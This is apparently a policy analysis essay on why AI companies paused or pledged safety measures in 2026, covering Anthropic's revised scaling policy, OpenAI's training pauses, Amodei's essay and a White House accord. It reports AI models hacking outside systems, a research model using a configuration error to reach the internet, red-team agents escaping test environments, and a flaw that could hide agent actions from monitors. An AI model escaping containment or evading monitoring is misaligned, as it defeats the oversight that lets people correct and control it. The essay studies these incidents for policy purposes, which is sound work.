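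The case is at an early stage. The subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to private arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling does not settle whether an unlawful agreement existed.

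### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

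Competition explains this change better than anything else, because the new exception covers the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. No lawsuit had asked the company to drop the promise, and the break-ins that made pauses popular came months later. Anthropic could defend the change on safety grounds, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful one take the lead. But a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will seldom pause in a close race, when safety work is most likely to suffer.

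Anthropic gave way on pausing that winter but refused to drop its limits on military use, which led to its dispute with the Defense Department. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have dropped those limits too. One difference is that Anthropic could keep its military limits whatever its rivals did, whereas the value of a pause depended on whether they paused too.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to the old promise. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, but lets the developer rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law may discourage firm promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking one but not for withdrawing it, though there is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic. Legislators could make promises harder to withdraw by requiring a developer to wait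 several months before a weaker framework takes effect.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage where models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two triggers: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework.

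OpenAI said the pause caused significant expense and delayed its research. Its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety work (The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*). He also wanted shared safety standards for the industry, but OpenAI acted alone this time, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reported.

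Incidents are the best explanation. Florida had already sued OpenAI, but no one had yet asked a court to limit its training, and LASST did not sue until the end of September. Earlier warnings from the company's own staff seem to have achieved less. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the models began hacking outsiders. Still, the effects of law and accidents are hard to separate completely, because a break-in gives plaintiffs evidence and so raises q. A second break-in would raise it further. OpenAI's lawyers presumably understood this in August, even without a new complaint.

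The September pause is a clearer test because the dates are close together. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Florida asked for its injunction on 28 September, and LASST sued the next day. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If the lawsuits had been the main reason for the pause, OpenAI would probably not have ended it in the same week as these filings.

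During the eleven days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between machines and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and cut its training environments off from the internet. The public did not learn that training had restarted until three weeks later, on 23 October, when OpenAI described this work in a post titled *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

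Outsiders could not confirm that the fixes were good enough. A day before the post, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

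Nobody could have made OpenAI extend either pause. Florida's request for independent approval of new models was still pending six weeks after OpenAI had restarted on its own authority. The order Florida wanted would also be more burdensome after the restart, because it would interrupt work in progress. An advocate who hears that a developer has paused should immediately ask it to agree in writing to give notice before restarting. OpenAI might accept, since a week's notice would burden it far less than a week's delay.

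### Amodei's essay and its timing

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two proposals depend on competitors and governments. This division matches the concession formula's prediction, because a company can host a few evaluators at modest cost, while slowing down alone could cost it billions.

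Amodei already wanted regulation in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI was moving much faster than political institutions and called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic probably explain why he went further in September. Legal pressure is a weak explanation, since the states and nonprofits had mostly been suing OpenAI. If anything, the September essay increased Anthropic's legal exposure, because the antitrust plaintiffs sued within a week.

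Self-interest may also have played a part. A slowdown tends to help leading companies stay ahead, and Anthropic was one of them. It was also about to sell shares to the public, though calling for slower progress would not normally attract investors. Sincere concern and commercial advantage were both reasons to call for a slowdown, so readers cannot tell from the essay which mattered more to him.

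A company that invites an outside evaluator can also end that evaluator's access. Anthropic could make its commitment harder to withdraw by signing a contract with the evaluators that guarantees them access for a fixed period and lets them publish their findings. A court could enforce that contract if the evaluators sued.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models, keep them from hacking other systems, and have an internal team check that these controls work. It also agrees to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

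These are sensible measures, and the promise about hacking covers the kind of conduct at issue in LASST's suit. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. The text requires a company to fix a serious problem that an auditor finds, but not to stop training. A company could probably meet these terms while developing models as fast as before.

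The theory of pre-emptive self-regulation fits the accord better than it fits either of OpenAI's pauses. Several states were demanding limits, the summer's incidents had alarmed the public, and the companies offered inexpensive controls that supporters could present as an answer. Basu reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text allows either view, because it says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Legal pressure probably contributed to the general threat of regulation, but LASST's suit cannot have caused the accord, because LASST filed it on the day of the signing. If the accord was an attempt to forestall action by the states, it failed quickly, since eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI two weeks later.

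Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue to enforce it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. But a state attorney general can sue a company for deception if it falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls. The Federal Trade Commission has used the same approach against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary privacy agreement between the United States and Europe. Advocates could begin by asking each signatory who its auditor is, what the auditor may inspect and when the board committee last met, since a false answer may break the law, although refusing to answer does not.
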